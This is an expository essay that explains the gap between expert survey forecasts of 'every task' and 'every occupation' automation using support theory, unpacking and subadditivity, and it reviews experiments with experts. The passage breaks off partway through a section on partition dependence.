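# Support theory, unpacking and subadditivity as explanations for inconsistent AI forecasts

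## Which AI forecasts contradict each other?

Support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probabilities, holds that people attach a probability to a description of an event rather than to the event itself, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. People tend to give a category a lower probability when it is named as a whole ("an accident") than when its parts are listed ("a car crash, a fall, a fire or some other accident"). Listing the parts is called *unpacking*. When the whole gets a lower probability than the sum of its separately judged parts, psychologists call it *subadditivity*.

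AI forecasts are an obvious place to look for effects of this kind because surveys ask about very broad events and describe them in more than one way. Researchers who estimate when machines will do every *task* better than people give dates decades earlier than researchers who estimate when machines will do every *occupation* better than people. Support theory may explain this contradiction, but that is a hypothesis, and no published experiment appears to have tested the theory on AI timelines. The contradiction itself is well documented, though nearly all of the evidence comes from one series of surveys.

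### The surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace and John Salvatier ran the first survey, which had 352 respondents, with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the detailed results. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, all of whom had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. For 2023, the team added four more publication venues, wrote to about 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses.

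The response rate was 15%, compared with 17% the year before. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers tried to keep opinions from affecting who took part by paying respondents, sending many reminders, and describing the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". They also tested the questions on people who explained aloud what they took each one to mean. This doesn't rule out misreadings, but it makes the crudest ones less likely.

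The respondents are experts in AI but not necessarily in forecasting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, reports that only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human machines. Most respondents were therefore probably working out an answer on the spot, with the question's wording in front of them.

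According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in the 2023 survey match those in the 2016 and 2022 versions, so researchers can check whether an odd result in one survey recurs in the next.

### Every task, every occupation

Two of the questions ask when machines will outperform people across the board.

One question concerns "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which the survey defines as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and should "think feasibility, not adoption". They should also assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption.

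The other concerns "full automation of labor", or FAOL. The survey calls an occupation fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". It repeats the jury member example and the line about feasibility. Full automation of labor arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable".

Before respondents reach the FAOL question, which asks about all occupations, they estimate when machines will be able to take over four specific ones: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Next they think of an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and estimate when it will be. No such questions come before the HLMI question.

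The survey software randomly assigns respondents to questions about either HLMI or FAOL. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

The survey also randomly assigns each respondent one of two answer formats, which they keep throughout. In the *fixed-probabilities* format, respondents say how many years it will take for the probability that the milestone has arrived to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the *fixed-years* format, they give the probability that the milestone will have arrived within each of three horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Either format produces three points on a curve of probability rising over time.

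Grace and colleagues combined hundreds of responses into one forecast by fitting a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and averaging the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve crosses 50%.

### The dates

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
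| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Both forecasts moved between rounds, and FAOL moved a lot, by 48 years between 2022 and 2023 alone. The difference between them never fell below sixty years. Measured from the day of the survey, the 2023 respondents put an even chance of HLMI 24 years away and an even chance of FAOL 93 years away. The difference is much smaller at the early end of the curve, where they gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. (Readers may also meet 2059 as the HLMI date from the 2022 round. That is the figure in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, an early summary, and the journal paper has 2060.)

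These forecasts are too old to be a guide to what AI researchers expect now. The newest dates from October 2023. Grace and colleagues mention that the median date on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. AI Impacts has also announced the results of its fourth round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose title goes on to call advanced AI "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The announcement does not give dates for HLMI or FAOL, so the comparison rests on the three earlier rounds. The age of the forecasts matters little here, because the question is how one population, at one time, answered two descriptions of nearly the same thing, and outdated forecasts can still be good evidence about that.

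The 2016 round shows the contradiction in more detail because AI Impacts also published the median answer for each occupation. The left half of the table comes from people who estimated years, and the right half comes from different people who estimated probabilities.

| Milestone | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 50 years |
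|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| An occupation among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| All tasks (HLMI) | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (within 40 years) |

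The bottom right entry is odd because a typo in the survey put 40 years there instead of 50. The medians differ from the 2016 headline dates, which work out at 45 years for HLMI and 120 for FAOL, because the headline dates pool both formats and average whole curves, while each median is the middle answer in one group.

In the column for a 50% chance, the median respondent asked about HLMI expected machines to do *every task* in 40 years. The median respondent asked about occupations expected machines to do the work of an AI researcher in 50 years, and the work of some hard-to-automate occupation in 100. The pattern is starker in the right half of the table. Within twenty years, HLMI got a 10% chance, the AI researcher 1%, and all occupations together 0.01%, a thousandth of the figure for HLMI.

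### Why the dates clash

An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the work of a surgeon, an AI researcher, or anyone else. FAOL must therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and the automation of each occupation must arrive no later than FAOL.

Probability theory has a rule for events that stand in this relation. If one event cannot happen without another, the first cannot be more probable than the second. This is *monotonicity*, and for any year *t* it gives

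P(HLMI by *t*) ≤ P(FAOL by *t*) ≤ P(machines can do occupation X by *t*)

for every occupation X. With dates, the order flips. A curve that always lies lower reaches 50% later, so the date for HLMI can be no earlier than the date for FAOL, and the date for FAOL can be no earlier than the date for the slowest occupation.

Suppose that an economy has only three occupations, and a forecaster gives machines a 90% chance of mastering truck driving by 2060, a 60% chance of mastering surgery and a 40% chance of mastering AI research. "Machines can do all three" is a *conjunction*, a claim that is true only if each of its parts is true. A conjunction cannot be more probable than its least probable part, so the forecaster can give this one at most 40%. That maximum is the right forecast if the forecaster is certain that any machine able to do AI research could also do the other two jobs. If the three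 achievements were independent, the probability would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 22%. It could be even lower, down to zero, if success in one field tends to go with failure in another. Any forecast from 0% to 40% can therefore be consistent with the other three, but a forecast of 50% would contradict them.

A *disjunction* is a claim that is true if at least one of its parts is true, so it must be at least as probable as its most probable part. Here, "Machines can do at least one of the three" must have a probability of at least 90%. Negating a conjunction gives a disjunction, and vice versa. Denying that machines can do all three jobs means asserting that they fail at one or more. Since the forecaster can give at most 40% to machines doing all three, they must give at least 60% to machines failing at one or more.

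Adding tasks that belong to no occupation, such as raising one's own children, can only make the date for HLMI later. Respondents put HLMI seventy years before FAOL, though putting it seventy years after would have been coherent.

AI Impacts treated the rule as a matter of logic in 2016, writing that HLMI "is logically required to be after full automation of labor". Grace and colleagues are more careful in the journal paper. They say that occupations might naturally be understood as complex tasks, as composed of tasks, or as closely connected with tasks, so reaching HLMI seems either to imply FAOL or to suggest that it is close. The caution is reasonable, since the rule binds only someone who takes "every task" to cover the work of every occupation, but that is surely the plain reading. The definition of FAOL even uses "task" for an occupation's work, in the phrase "carry out the task better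 and more cheaply". Even if HLMI only suggested that FAOL was close, a difference of about seventy years would still need explaining.

Within the group that answered about occupations, the 2016 medians mostly respect the rule. The median for all occupations is later than those for truck drivers, salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. The one exception is the occupation that respondents expected to be among the last, which has a median of 100 years against 90 for all occupations. However, the research paper on the same survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), lists 100 years for full automation of labor, which makes the two medians equal. Because this small discrepancy depends on the source, it is not reliable evidence of a contradiction within the group. The large violations all appear when the HLMI group's answers are compared with those of the occupations group.

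### Two groups, no confessed contradiction

No respondent in this comparison gave both dates, so the word "contradict" needs some care. One group said 40 years for every task, while another said 50 years for AI researchers and 90 or 100 for everything.

Random assignment still makes the comparison informative. If respondents had picked their own question, optimists might have chosen HLMI and pessimists FAOL, and the difference would have reflected two kinds of people. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance, which is a poor explanation for a difference of more than sixty years in the same direction in three separate surveys. Something about the questions must produce it. That could be their wording or their context, including the questions that come just before, and the survey design doesn't separate these effects.

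If every respondent would have answered both questionnaires coherently, with a probability for HLMI never above their probability for FAOL, the average HLMI curve would lie on or below the average FAOL curve, apart from sampling error, because averaging preserves that order. The HLMI curve actually lies well above the FAOL curve. So at least some researchers would give a forecast on the HLMI questionnaire that is inconsistent with the one they would give on the FAOL questionnaire.

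But this still doesn't show that any individual was incoherent. Suppose a researcher would say 40 years if asked about HLMI, but is randomly assigned the questions about occupations instead. Thinking about surgeons, and then about whichever occupation seems hardest to automate, convinces the researcher that progress will be slower than it had seemed, so they answer 90 years for full automation. If they had then been asked about HLMI, they might well have said 90 years or more. This researcher never held two conflicting beliefs at once, because answering the questionnaire changed their beliefs. Another researcher might have a settled view and take "every task" to mean something less demanding than the survey's designers intended. To find out whether individuals contradict themselves, a survey would have to ask the same people both questions and check whether they notice a conflict.

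The distinction matters less to people who use the forecasts, because the published date depends on the question either way. AI Impacts' early summary of the 2022 round headlined the HLMI date, left out the FAOL answers, and called the omission a bias. AI Impacts' later reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends pooling the two sets of answers, with only moderate confidence that this is an improvement. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the HLMI date of 2047 and lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys.

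Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They say it may be a framing effect, may arise because respondents see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply, or may come from some other difference between the two sets of questions.

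## What does support theory say about how people judge probability?

If the difference between forecasts for the two AI milestones is a framing effect, the wording of the question changed the answer. In *Support Theory*, the psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994) gave a general account of how wording can affect probability judgments.

Earlier theories of belief attached a number to each event. Bayesians hold that a person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, so the number for an event should equal the sum of the numbers for its mutually exclusive parts. Other theorists, whom Tversky and Koehler call revisionists, proposed different laws but still gave each event one number. Tversky and Koehler instead attached numbers to descriptions of events, which they called *hypotheses*. If a Democratic president is running for re-election, "the incumbent wins" and "the Democratic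 candidate wins" are two hypotheses about the same event, and a voter may find one more convincing than the other.

Support theory attaches probabilities to descriptions of events, rather than to the events themselves, so that researchers can try to work out which descriptions people will judge more probable. A theory that gives each event a single probability can only treat the effects of wording as mistakes.

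### From support to probability

In the theory, every hypothesis A has some *support*, s(A), a positive number that stands for the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. The person judges the probability of a *focal hypothesis* A against an *alternative* B, on the understanding that exactly one of the two is true. The judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

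If A has a support of 30 and B has 20, the person gives A a probability of 60%. Supports of 3 and 2 would give the same answer, because only the proportion matters.

Support can come from hard data, such as the homicide rate, or from a quick impression. Narens's *A Foundation for Support Theory Based on a Non-Boolean Event Space* quotes several examples from the 1994 paper. People may judge whether Bill is an accountant by how well he fits the stereotype of one (*representativeness*). They may judge the chance of an oil spill by how easily similar accidents come to mind (*availability*). Or they may think of an argument, such as that a guilty defendant would not have reported the crime.

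Support differs from probability in that new evidence can increase it for every hypothesis at once. If a detective learns that all five suspects in a murder lied about where they were, each looks more suspicious, so the support for each one's guilt increases. Their probabilities of guilt cannot all increase if exactly one of them did it.

One law of probability does survive in the theory. Swap the focal hypothesis and the alternative, and add the two judgments:

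P(A, B) + P(B, A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) + s(B) / (s(B) + s(A)) = 1

Under *binary complementarity*, if one person judges how likely A is and another judges how likely B is, their answers should add up to 100%, provided that both see the same support for each description. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) reports that experimenters typically find this when a question sets one specific possibility against another, though a few studies have found exceptions.

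The result rules out one simple explanation for much of what follows, that people favour whichever hypothesis a question asks about. If they did, both answers would be too high and would add up to more than 100%.

### What happens when someone lists the parts

"Ann majors in a natural science" is a packed description. "Ann majors in a biological science or a physical science" unpacks it. Both refer to the same event, but only the second contains an "or". Psychologists therefore call the packed description an *implicit* disjunction and the unpacked one an *explicit* disjunction.

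Let A be the packed description, and let B and C be mutually exclusive parts that together make up the whole of A. Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997), in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*, assumed that

s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

The inequality on the left, *implicit subadditivity*, means that a category has at most as much support when it is named as when its parts are listed. For example, "homicide" has at most as much support as "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". The inequality on the right, *explicit subadditivity*, means that the list, judged as a single hypothesis, has at most as much support as its parts have in total when people judge them one at a time.

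In the 1994 version, the relation on the right was an equality, meaning the list had as much support as its separately judged parts combined. All the loss of support therefore came from packing the parts into a category. Rottenstreich and Tversky found examples where the equality failed, so they weakened it to an inequality.

They suggested two reasons why a list might have less support than its parts do in total. One is *repacking*. Someone who reads "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" may merge the two back into "homicide" and judge that. The other is *anchoring*, which means starting from one number and adjusting it too little. The person might first judge how likely it is that an acquaintance was the killer, then raise that estimate too little to account for strangers.

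Narens describes the loss of support on the right of the chain, from separate parts to a list, as large and robust, and says the same of the loss across the whole chain, from separate parts to packed category. The evidence that a packed category has strictly less support than a list is much weaker, and some lists don't raise the judged probability at all. A researcher who puts a list into a single question should therefore expect a less reliable effect than one who asks about each part separately and adds up the answers.

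### A worked example

Suppose an investigator knows a house fire was either an accident or arson, and has to judge the probability that it was an accident. "An accident" has a support of 30 and "arson" has 20 (both values are invented).

If someone unpacks the focal hypothesis into "a kitchen fire, an electrical fault or some other accident", its support rises to 45. If someone instead leaves the accident packed and unpacks the alternative into "arson for the insurance money, arson by a vandal or arson for some other reason", the alternative's support rises to 30. The investigator's evidence does not change in either case.

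| Accident | Arson | Calculation | Judged probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packed | Packed | 30 / (30 + 20) | 60% |
| Unpacked | Packed | 45 / (45 + 20) | 69% |
| Packed | Unpacked | 30 / (30 + 30) | 50% |
| Unpacked | Unpacked | 45 / (45 + 30) | 60% |

Unpacking the accident hypothesis raises the judged probability of an accident, and unpacking the arson hypothesis lowers it. Tversky and Koehler tested these two predictions first, and their experiments confirmed both.

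In the last row, unpacking both hypotheses multiplied each support by 1.5, so the probability went back to 60%. Added detail changes a judgment only when it raises support for one hypothesis proportionally more than for the other. To predict how a new wording will change an answer, one has to know how it affects both hypotheses, even when the alternative is just the unstated possibility that the event doesn't happen.

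### Natural deaths and telephone numbers

The best-known test in the 1994 paper concerns causes of death. Some people judged the probability that a person had died of natural causes. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. Because the list includes "other natural causes", it covers exactly the same deaths as the category, but people gave it a higher probability.

Participants who raised their estimates may have been responding sensibly to new information rather than making an error. People usually mention things for a reason, so a participant who reads "heart disease" may take it as a hint that heart disease is relevant.

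To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked participants to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Someone whose number ended in 3, for example, estimated the percentage with three children. The digit was arbitrary, so participants had no good reason to take it as a hint from the experimenter. The estimates for the ten digits added up to more than 100%, which is impossible for the true percentages because a couple has only one number of children at a time.

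The participants were also estimating a percentage of couples, which is a frequency. Subadditivity appeared even though Tversky and Koehler found that it is weaker for frequencies than for the probability of a single case. But the experiment compared separate questions and did not list examples within one question, so it does not rule out that readers take an experimenter's choice of two or three examples as a hint.

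The effect also occurs outside probability judgments. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (*Applied Cognitive Psychology*, 2026) reports a study about travel in which unpacking significantly raised people's estimates of CO2 emissions.

### Why separate judgments add up to more than 100%

*The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) looked more closely at what happens when people judge each possibility separately. The researchers told 115 Stanford students and staff about imaginary college students, each majoring in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. For each student, participants learned one course the student had taken and judged the probability of one major. Over 16 questions, every participant judged all four majors for each of four courses.

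The instructions pointed out that a 35% chance of one major means a 65% chance of some other major, but only 7 of the 115 participants gave the four majors probabilities that added up to 100% or less. Hints in the questions are unlikely to explain the high totals, since the questions covered every major equally.

Support theory explains the result through the alternative. Someone who judges whether a student majors in economics weighs economics against "not economics", a packed description of the other three majors. Koehler and colleagues call this the *residual* hypothesis, and write its support as

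s(not economics) = w × (s(political science) + s(psychology) + s(sociology))

where w is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose that each major has a support of 10. If w is 1, nothing is lost by packing, and the judged probability of economics is 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%. The same goes for the other three majors, so the total is 100%. If w is 0.5, the judged probability of economics is 10 / (10 + 15), or 40%, and the total is 160%. Each major gets too much when it is the focal hypothesis because its rivals get too little.

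In this example, doubling every support would change nothing as long as w stayed the same. Koehler and colleagues proposed that w does change, and that it falls as the focal hypothesis gets stronger:

w = 1 − β × s(A)

Here β is a positive constant. If β is 0.02 and each major has a support of 10, w is 0.8 and the total is about 118%. If new evidence doubles all four supports to 20, w drops to 0.6 and the total rises to about 143%. Koehler and colleagues call this the *enhancement effect*. Evidence that fits every possibility should push the total further above 100%, even though it doesn't help tell the possibilities apart.

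The experiment supported this. Totals were higher when the imaginary student had taken a course typical for a social scientist, such as statistics or Western civilization, than when the student had taken French literature or modern physics. In another experiment, people judged the guilt of five murder suspects, and the total was higher when the story implicated all five more strongly.

These results are hard to reconcile with some of the revisionist theories. In Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, for example, a person with weak evidence can hold back some belief from every possibility, so the total can be below 100% and rises towards it as evidence comes in. The totals in these experiments started above 100% and rose further. The judgments of physicians and options traders also add up to more than 100%.

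### Memory and attention

Why would a list have more support than the category it describes? Koehler and colleagues give two possible reasons, which can work together.

One is *memory*. A list can remind people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook. Someone who thinks about "natural causes" may recall heart disease and cancer but not kidney failure. If people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a forgotten example adds nothing to the category's support.

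The other is *attention*. Naming a possibility can give it more weight, even if nobody had forgotten it. Brenner and Koehler use the example of Joe flying to Miami this year. Adding "for business or for pleasure" invites people to look for evidence of each, though it would hardly remind anyone of a reason for travel they had forgotten.

Memory alone can't easily explain the experiment with college majors. Participants knew there were only four majors and judged each one repeatedly, yet they still gave "some other major" too little weight. Apparently people form one overall impression of a category instead of going through its members and adding them up, so evidence about the individual members gets lost.

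Brenner and Koehler describe how this could happen in an election with a popular incumbent and three challengers. A person judging the incumbent's chances may think only of evidence against the incumbent, such as a business scandal, and overlook each challenger's strengths. A person judging the weakest challenger's chances is more likely to consider the other candidates one by one, since each is an obvious obstacle. This would explain why w falls as the focal hypothesis gets stronger.

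If memory is responsible, a forecaster who already knows all the parts should gain little from seeing them listed, but if attention is responsible, the list can still affect their judgment.

### A ceiling but no floor

The 1997 inequality sets an upper limit on the support a category can have but no lower limit, so it allows a category to have less support than one of its parts.

Ordinary probability rules this out because it is additive. If P(A) = P(B) + P(C), and P(C) cannot be negative, then P(A) cannot be lower than P(B). Narens (2003), in *A theory of belief*, states the general result that additive degrees of belief are always monotonic. In support theory, the support for A is at most the sum of the supports for B and C, so this argument no longer works. If B has a support of 35 and C has 20, the support for A cannot exceed 55, but it could be 40, 30 or 5, and the last two are lower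 than B's.

Suppose the investigator in the house fire example has seen a scorched pan on the stove. "A kitchen fire" now has a support of 35, and "some other cause" has 15, so the investigator gives a kitchen fire a probability of 35 / (35 + 15), or 70%. But if "an accident" still has a support of 30 against 20 for arson, the same investigator gives an accident only 60%. Every kitchen fire in the example is an accident, so these answers violate monotonicity, even though they satisfy every inequality in support theory.

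A contradiction like this can arise only if a category has less support than one of its parts on at least one side of the comparison. If "an accident" had at least as much support as "a kitchen fire", and "some other cause" had at least as much as "arson", the formula would never give the kitchen fire the higher probability. The category with too little support may therefore be the alternative, "some other cause", where the shortfall is harder to notice.

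Data that Koehler and colleagues collected for another purpose show how a shortfall might arise. To measure support independently, they asked 46 other students to rate from 0 to 10 how closely each course was related to each of the four majors and to "the social sciences as a whole".

| Course | Social sciences as a whole | Highest-rated major | Average of the four majors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 7.31 | 8.73 (economics) | 7.26 |
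| Western civilization | 6.91 | 7.26 (political science and sociology) | 6.53 |
| French literature | 3.36 | 3.50 (sociology) | 2.80 |
| Modern physics | 2.44 | 2.46 (economics) | 2.02 |

For all four courses, the category scored lower than its best-matching member. Koehler and colleagues suggest that students judged the category by thinking of the major that best fitted the course. That explanation is consistent with the ratings for French literature and modern physics, but for statistics the category's rating is close to the average of the four majors and well below the rating for economics. Most of the shortfalls are tiny, and only the one for statistics is large. The students were rating relatedness, and it makes sense to call statistics more closely related to economics than to social science in general. Such ratings are a problem only if people use them as evidence for a probability.

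People sometimes appear to judge a category to be less probable than something it includes. Bar-Hillel and Neter (1993) studied this error, called the *disjunction fallacy*, in *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It*. They point out that it has the same logical form as the better-known *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge "A and B" to be more probable than A. "A and B" covers only the cases of A in which B is also true, so someone who commits the conjunction fallacy has rated a part above the whole. An extra detail can make a description more convincing even though it makes the event less probable.

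Carlson and Yates give another reason to be cautious about applying results from one kind of question to another. People who rank several possibilities can compare them directly and focus on their differences, while people who give numbers usually have to judge each possibility by itself. An error that appears in rankings may therefore not appear in numerical estimates, which are what AI researchers gave in the surveys.

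None of these fallacies follows from the formulas of support theory, so to predict one, a researcher has to add an assumption about what evidence each description brings to mind. Narens revises the theory to allow for such assumptions by separating what a description means from what a person thinks of on reading it. For example, "accident" has a broader meaning than "kitchen fire", but "kitchen fire" can bring more to mind.

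The lack of a lower bound matters for AI forecasts because the conflict between them also violates monotonicity. Support theory allows the researchers' answers, but it would also have allowed consistent ones. To get a definite prediction from the theory, someone would have to measure the support for each description separately, as Koehler and colleagues did with their ratings, and then check whether the forecasts follow. Koehler and colleagues acknowledge that even this method has a weakness, because people who rate how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis may just be reporting how probable they think it is.

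## Does expertise remove the effect?

Much of the early evidence for support theory came from students, while the AI surveys polled specialists. Expertise should offer some protection if listing possibilities works mainly by reminding people of ones they had forgotten, but less if it works by drawing attention to the possibilities listed.

Psychologists have tested mechanics, physicians, lawyers and financial traders on problems from their own fields. Some evidence suggests expertise weakens the effect, but specialists in all four fields still showed it.

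### Mechanics and missing causes

Engineers draw *fault trees*, diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied whether people notice when branches are missing. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, mischief and "all other problems".

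*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later chapter by the same three psychologists, gives the instructions and the figures. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays fell under each branch. One group of 93 students saw the full tree, and two groups of 29 and 26 saw trees with three branches removed. The causes on the missing branches could still stop a car from starting, so these students should have counted those delays under "all other problems".

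| Who judged | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other" needed after removal | "Other" given after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students who saw no branches for starting, ignition or mischief should have added 39 percentage points to "other", but they added about 6. They assigned most of the rest to causes they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

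The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. When branches were missing from the tree, their estimates moved about two-fifths as far as they should have, compared with about a sixth for students who saw the same tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as laypeople, which understates the difference. The comparison is rough, because only 13 mechanics judged the full tree and 16 the pruned one.

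A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), found a similar result. In its first experiment, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they also failed to adjust fully for the missing branches. Later experiments in the study suggest a reason for the difference. People with little knowledge were influenced by how easily causes seemed to come to mind, while people with more knowledge were influenced by the causes they actually recalled.

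Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested forgetting against two other possible explanations for the fault-tree results, ambiguity and credibility. Someone who thinks of a faulty ignition switch might count it under "battery" because the labels are ambiguous. Or they might trust that whoever drew the tree included every important cause, which would be sensible in most settings.

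Two other findings are more directly relevant to surveys. In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start, for any reason, than people who saw the full tree did. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a cause seemed more important when they split its branch in two. Adding detail to the branches had only small effects.

### Physicians

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 house officers (junior hospital doctors) at Stanford a short case to diagnose. The patient was a 22-year-old actress who had come to the emergency department after 12 hours of pain in her lower right abdomen. Her last normal period was four weeks earlier.

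Half the doctors, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had three more diagnoses on their list: appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told everyone that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities should add up to 100%.

"None of the above" on the short list covers the same conditions as the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" on the long list combined. Doctors who saw the short list gave these conditions an average probability of 50%, while those who saw the long list gave them 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. The remaining 19% and 15% went to ectopic pregnancy.

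House officers already know about appendicitis. The doctors with the short list may have failed to think of it at that moment, or they may have thought of it and given it too little weight. We can't tell which from this experiment.

Forgetting is much less likely to explain the next result. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University a description of a 67-year-old retired farmer who had a heart attack and no serious complications. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes, assigned at random.

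| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Survives more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

The four outcomes divide up the patient's remaining life, and a physician is unlikely to forget that a patient might live for five more years. The physicians also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to take the question as a hint that the outcome they were given was especially likely. All four averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. Only about 13 physicians judged each outcome, but the 95% confidence interval for the total was 134% to 194%, well above 100%.

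To check whether the physicians had simply overestimated whatever outcome they were asked about, the researchers gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the probability that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and the other half judged the probability that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which total 99%. This fits support theory, which predicts a total near 100% for two complementary outcomes and a higher total for more than two. However, the researchers ran this check on students rather than on the physicians whose answers added up to 164%.

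A case's description can also affect what people decide to do. Another 148 medical students read about a journalist with lupus, a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned five possible diagnoses, 32% recommended a CAT scan of the head. When it mentioned only sinusitis, which doesn't normally call for a scan, 20% did. Here the students may have reasonably taken the choice of examples as a hint. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that such hints may contribute to the effect, but argue that they can't explain all of it.

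### Lawyers and traders

Attorneys have to judge probabilities whenever they advise a client to settle or go to trial. Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, ran six studies with attorneys on tort, child custody and antitrust cases, and found strong evidence of bias in all six. The first three tested whether the probabilities of two complementary outcomes added up to 100%, and whether the total rose when the outcomes were divided more finely. Two more tested whether attorneys gave an outcome a higher probability when the question spelled out the ways it could happen.

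In the last study, which concerned attorneys' advice, spelling out the ways to win made rejecting a settlement offer more attractive, and spelling out the ways to lose made accepting it more attractive. A lawyer can therefore influence the decision by describing one side of a case in more detail, without saying anything false.

Options traders are a harder test, because they price uncertain events for a living. Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, asked professional traders to price bets with known odds and bets whose payout depended on future stock prices.

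When the traders knew the odds, they priced bets at their expected value, which is the payout multiplied by the probability of winning. A one-in-three chance of $150, for example, is worth $50. So the traders knew how to handle probabilities, but the prices they gave for bets on stocks broke the rules of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty.

To illustrate the pattern with an invented example, suppose a stock will end the month in a low, middle or high range, and a ticket pays $100 if the stock ends in a range the ticket covers. A trader values a ticket for the middle range alone at $40. Adding the middle range to a ticket that already covers the low range raises its value by only $25, and adding it to a ticket that covers both other ranges raises its value by $35. The middle range adds most when it makes an impossible payout possible or a possible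 payout certain. Fox and colleagues attribute the traders' pattern to subadditive probability judgments. Separate tickets for the three ranges would then cost more than $100 in total, though together they always pay exactly $100.

The traders' expertise seems to have protected them from the effect when they knew the odds. It protected them less when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as researchers do in the AI surveys.

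### A pull towards equal shares

Another possible explanation for the diagnosis experiment is that the doctors tended to divide the probability equally among the entries they were shown. Equal shares of the long list would have given each of its six entries about 17%. Gastroenteritis got 16%, ectopic pregnancy got 15%, and the other four got 69% between them, where equal shares would have given them 67%. These averages are close to equal shares, but they don't show that any one doctor divided the probability equally. The short list fits less well, because equal shares would have given its three entries 33% each and the doctors gave them 31%, 19% and 50%.

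Fox and Clemen (2005) studied this tendency in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. They suggest that people start with an *ignorance prior*, which gives every category in the question the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know. The resulting judgment depends on how the question divides up the possibilities, an effect called *partition dependence*.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* expresses the idea as a weighted average of the evidence and the equal shares. For one of *n* categories, it can be written as

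P(A) = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × E(A)

Here E(A) is the probability a person would give on the evidence alone, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on equal shares. If A covers several categories, it gets a share for each.

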